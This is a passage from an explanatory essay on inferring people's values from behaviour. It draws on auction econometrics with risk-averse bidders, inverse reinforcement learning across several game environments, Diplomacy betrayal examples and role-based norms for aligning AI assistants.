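The bidders' attitudes to risk cause a more basic problem. A cautious bidder bids higher, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. Suppose a profit of *x* is worth *x*^θ to a bidder, where θ is 1 for someone who cares only about average profit and smaller for someone more cautious. The formula becomes

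*v* = *b* + θ × *G*(*b*) / [(*n* − 1) × *g*(*b*)]

With two bidders, the bid of 0.40 in the earlier example implies a value of 0.80 if θ is 1 but 0.60 if θ is ½. This table gives the highest bids from two groups whose values are evenly spread from 0 to some maximum.

| | Highest bid, two bidders | Highest bid, five bidders |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, values up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| θ = ½, values up to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

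In two-bidder auctions, both groups' bids are evenly spread from 0 to 0.50, so their logs are identical. In five-bidder auctions, the logs differ because the cautious group has less room to raise its bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009) proved the general result in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*. Bids alone do not determine the values of risk-averse bidders, but changes in the number of bidders can reveal their attitude to risk, provided that the number is unrelated to how much they value the item.

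That condition fails if better paintings attract more people. Higher bids in the larger auctions might then come from the paintings rather than the competition. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* shows that weaker assumptions can still give a range of possible answers. Bidders may also not know how their rivals' values are spread, and may dislike that uncertainty. According to *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (2015), an analyst who doesn't know the shape of the bidders' utility function can't detect this dislike just by changing the number of bidders.

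A method can also give a unique answer that is wrong. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) starts from a different account of how bidders deal with uncertainty about their rivals, and also derives exactly one distribution of values from the bids. Researchers can't tell from the bids alone which account is correct.

### Two games, two equations

Changing the number of bidders helps because it changes the incentives but not the bidders' values. The same idea can work for reward learning. In the earlier Diplomacy example, the player's reward was *w* × score + *c*, and we couldn't separate *w*, the worth of a point, from *c*, the player's other concerns, using one log. We could infer only that a stab for 5 points was worth 3 more to the player than loyalty.

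Suppose the same person also plays a variant in which the same stab gains 8 points, and that log puts its value at 6. Then

5*w* + *c* = 3

8*w* + *c* = 6

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *w* = 1, so *c* = −2. Neither log alone could have shown that the player dislikes betrayal.

This calculation works only if the 3 and the 6 are on the same scale. Under the formula for noisy play, a log determines only the reward multiplied by η, the player's carefulness. If the player chose twice as carefully in the variant, an analyst who didn't know this would read the 6 as 12. The equations would then give *w* = 3 and *c* = −12, making the dislike of betrayal look six times as strong as it is.

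*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a learned reward moved to another environment is defined only after someone fixes a normalization, a convention for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proposes inferring players' rewards and their degree of rationality together in competitive games. That removes the need to know η in advance, but someone must still set the size of the payoffs by convention.

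A third game can provide a check. If a stab there gains 10 points, the value inferred from the log should be 8, and any other figure means that some assumption is wrong. But this check can miss an important mistake. Suppose a point is really worth 2 to this player, who also feels worse by 1 for every point taken from an ally, on top of the fixed dislike of 2. A stab for 5 points is then worth 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, one for 8 points is worth 6, and one for 10 points is worth 8. All three values also fit the wrong conclusion that a point is worth 1, because guilt that grows in proportion to the points taken looks the same in the log as caring less about points.

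### What several environments can prove

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person's reward in any task is the sum of a known reward for the task and a fixed part that the person brings to every task, such as concern for health or moral principles. For example, a driver may get a reward for parking, but a considerate driver will also avoid boxing in the neighboring cars.

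A learner can't identify the fixed part by watching one task, but it can narrow it down quickly if it may design the tasks. In the proof, the learner offers the person a choice between staying put and moving to a reference situation, and adjusts the reward for staying until the person is close to indifferent. A game designer could do something similar with betrayal. If a player's dislike of betrayal is worth between 0 and 8 points, the designer first offers 4 points for betraying someone. If the player refuses, the next offer is 6, and if the player accepts that, the next is 5. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold.

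This measures the strength of the dislike in points, assuming that a point is always worth the same to the player and that the player always takes the better option. It can't be used to compare players, because some may care more about points than others.

Nobody designed the tasks in a stored game log for this purpose. When the learner can't choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues offer no general guarantee that it will find the fixed part, but they prove that an assistant which proposes actions and receives corrections will make only a limited number of serious mistakes. If the tasks are all alike, the assistant can copy the first correction from then on, and serve the person well in those tasks without learning why they act as they do.

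*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why even noisy choices in one environment do not determine the player's reward. A player can choose a move for its own sake or for where it leads. Someone who keeps climbing a tower in a shooting game may like the climb or want the rifle at the top. With 10 situations and 4 moves in each, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the frequencies of the moves supply only 30 equations. The 10 numbers left undetermined are what each situation is worth to the player, including everything that may follow from it.

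Moving the rifle would help separate the game's incentives from the player's values. Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can determine the player's reward up to a constant by observing play in two environments where the same moves have sufficiently different consequences. A difference in how much the player cares about the future can also be enough. The player's reward must be the same in both environments, and the analyst must know how random the player's choices are.

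Varying the rules will not reveal everything a player feels. The chess player's thrill at going a queen ahead, for example, cancels out over a game, so it never changes which move is best under any rules.

When demonstrations are hard to collect, the choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first tries every available environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one that would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. In the paper's experiments, this produced an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The company behind an online game could apply the same idea by changing maps or point values on different evenings. Someone with only the old logs could at best select their most informative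 parts.

The requirements are stricter when the player has rivals. Liu and Lin show that an analyst needs variation both in how the game responds to moves and in how the rivals play, and that more of one generally can't make up for a lack of the other. Even in a game with only two situations and two moves each for the player and the rival, recovering an unrestricted payoff takes two sets of rules and three different rival strategies. The variation also has to be large. If the differences between the rivals' strategies shrink to a tenth of their size, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on what two rivals do together.

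### Does the player's side stay fixed?

All these results assume that the person has the same concerns in every environment. Liu and Lin write of this assumption, "Without it, each measurement would be a separate game." For human players, this is the weakest premise of the approach, because people can cooperate much more or much less in a game when only its name changes.

Assuming that *c* is fixed when it isn't can make a player's scruples look stronger than they are. In the Diplomacy example, suppose that a point is worth 1 and the player's dislike of betrayal is 2 in the ordinary game. In the variant, everyone treats treachery as a joke, so the player's dislike of it disappears. The values inferred from the logs will be 3 for the stab in the ordinary game and 8 for the one in the variant. An analyst who assumes that *c* is fixed will calculate a *w* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about −5.3.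 The analyst will then conclude that the player has very strong scruples, even though the player had none in the variant.

*Data for IRL*, a post on the data needed to learn human values, argues that each context may have its own reward function. Its example is that freedom matters in a discussion of Covid-19 measures but not in one about nuclear disarmament, while safety matters in both but in different ways. The post concludes that a learner needs data from many different contexts. One commenter didn't see this as a crucial obstacle and considered people's poor planning and false beliefs much harder problems. The commenter may be right about a learner that has data from every context where it will act, but someone who hopes to learn about honesty at work from Diplomacy has no data from the workplace.

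A defender of the method can reply that a fixed concern may have different effects in different places. Someone might think it fine to deceive people who have agreed to it and terrible to deceive anyone else. To represent this, we could write

*c* = −*k*₁ × (lies to people who agreed) − *k*₂ × (lies to people who didn't)

With *k*₁ = 0 and *k*₂ = 100, this person lies happily in Diplomacy and hardly ever at work, though both numbers are the same in both settings. In this sense, the premise of a fixed *c* may be quite reasonable, as long as the analyst has listed the right features.

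But players of Diplomacy and poker have agreed to the lies those games allow, so the second term is zero in nearly every move. A million more games would improve the estimate of *k*₁ but not of *k*₂. Variation between games helps only with concerns that the games affect differently. An analyst who wants to estimate *k*₂ should look for the rare moments when consent is missing or doubtful, such as when an experienced player faces a beginner who doesn't understand that promises aren't binding. If the player deceives experts but warns the beginner, that is evidence about *k*₂ that the other games couldn't provide.

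### Choosing, quitting, refusing and explaining

Players also make choices about games, such as whether to play one at all, and these are often better evidence of what they value than their moves. Economists use similar evidence when they study auctions. In the timber study, according to Athey and Haile, companies' decisions about whether to take part helped reveal what it cost them to gather the information they needed.

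Someone who gives up a high rank in a shooting game to play a cooperative building game has chosen between two whole activities, a choice that the shooting game doesn't score. The player may still have switched for reasons unrelated to their values, such as following a friend or finding the new game on sale. A pattern of similar choices over several years, with different friends and different prices, would be stronger evidence of what they value. A store that sells many games could see such a pattern, but the publisher of one game would see only that the player had stopped logging in.

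When players quit can be informative for the same reason. Continuing to play shows only that the player preferred the game to the alternatives at that moment, and they may regret it later. But a player who regularly leaves at 7 p.m., whether winning or losing, and accepts the penalty for abandoning a match evidently values something more than their rank. The log doesn't record what that is, which could be a child's bedtime or a favorite television program.

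When a player refuses a permitted move that would benefit them, the refusal is evidence of their values from inside the game, as sharing onions was in the kitchen experiment. A player who turns down a stab worth 5 points must dislike stabbing more than they value those points, provided that they noticed the opportunity, believed it would work and expected nothing in return for loyalty. The clearest evidence would come from the last turn of an anonymous game, if the player declined to stab an ally they will never meet again using a maneuver they have used before.

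The player might also have stopped caring about points. An analyst could rule this out by checking what the player does for smaller gains. Someone who spends twenty minutes fighting over one point and then gives up five to keep a promise still cares about the score. Refusing to break a promise for points comes close to Nguyen's refused lessons, and a log can contain such a refusal. But it shows concern for promises between players, and the player may feel differently about promises to an employer.

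Researchers can also ask players what they value. Players can answer about situations that no game contains, and it's hard to see how to identify a value, which is something a person would endorse on reflection, without inviting the person to reflect. The commenter on *Data for IRL* expected that asking people to compare outcomes would work better than inferring rewards from their behavior. But people flatter themselves, and they can say that honesty matters without having to act honestly.

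Refusals and statements are stronger evidence together because they have different weaknesses. A statement may be self-flattery, and a refusal may be inattention. If a player says that promises matter to them, and the log shows that they lost a tournament by keeping one, neither explains the evidence well. If the player says so but betrays every ally, they may be a hypocrite, or they may think that promises in Diplomacy don't count. Asking the player one more question would help to distinguish these possibilities, but logging another hundred games probably wouldn't.

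### Norms for a role

Separating a game's incentives from a player's values assumes that the player has stable preferences to find. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI developers should look for them. They argue that preferences don't capture everything that people's values mean to them, that people construct preferences from those values as they go, and that some values can't be put on a common scale. They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects could negotiate and agree on.

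On this view, a developer can build an AI that negotiates for a customer without knowing whether the person playing Russia values honesty. The norms of a negotiator's role would determine which statements have to be true. A poker program has a different role, in which bluffing is fine. Game logs would still be useful as evidence of a particular game's norms. If players shrug off broken alliances but complain to the moderators about threats, a developer can learn from those reactions what the players accept from one another.

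The approach replaces some difficulties with others. Players may tolerate conduct that nobody should want an AI to copy, so the developer can't simply take the norms from the log. People with different values also have to agree on the norms, and they may not. Even agreed norms leave many choices undecided. An assistant that is forbidden to lie to a seller still needs to know something about the customer's preferences to choose between a lower price and an earlier delivery.

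### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that people have values to infer but objects to inferring them from behavior alone, because most of what people care about never shows in their actions. For example, De Font-Reaulx would hate to have a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one. We can still be confident that a stranger feels the same, because a scorpion threatens other things the stranger surely values, such as health.

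De Font-Reaulx therefore suggests that an AI should model why people value things. If Miriam gets a flu shot, a simple reward learner may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. A better one would infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and could go on to predict what else she will do to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *xᵢ*)

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for itself, and each impact is how much the person expects *o* to change their prospects for some other outcome *xᵢ* that they care about.

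This fits Nguyen's racquetball better than an ordinary reward function does. Suppose free lessons would raise Nguyen's chance of winning a match from 50% to 90%, but cut the chance that he enjoys it from 80% to 30%. If an enjoyable match is worth 10 to him and a win has no lasting worth, the lessons are worth 10 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −5. To a player who cares only about winning and values a win at 10, they are worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4. The two players could hit the same shots, but under the model only the second would accept the lessons.

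The numbers in that example can't be worked out from the rallies alone. Someone would need to know already that Nguyen cares about enjoyment, or guess it from what people are usually like. That guess has consequences outside the game that an observer can check, starting with the offer of lessons, whereas an ordinary reward function that covers only how much a player wants to win doesn't indicate what to check.

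The method also depends on people's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because they think it harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help that person to smoke. The same problem could easily arise with a competitive player who practices six hours a day for a tournament because they mistakenly believe that champions are never lonely. An AI that correctly inferred this reason would still have to decide whether to help with the practice or with the loneliness.
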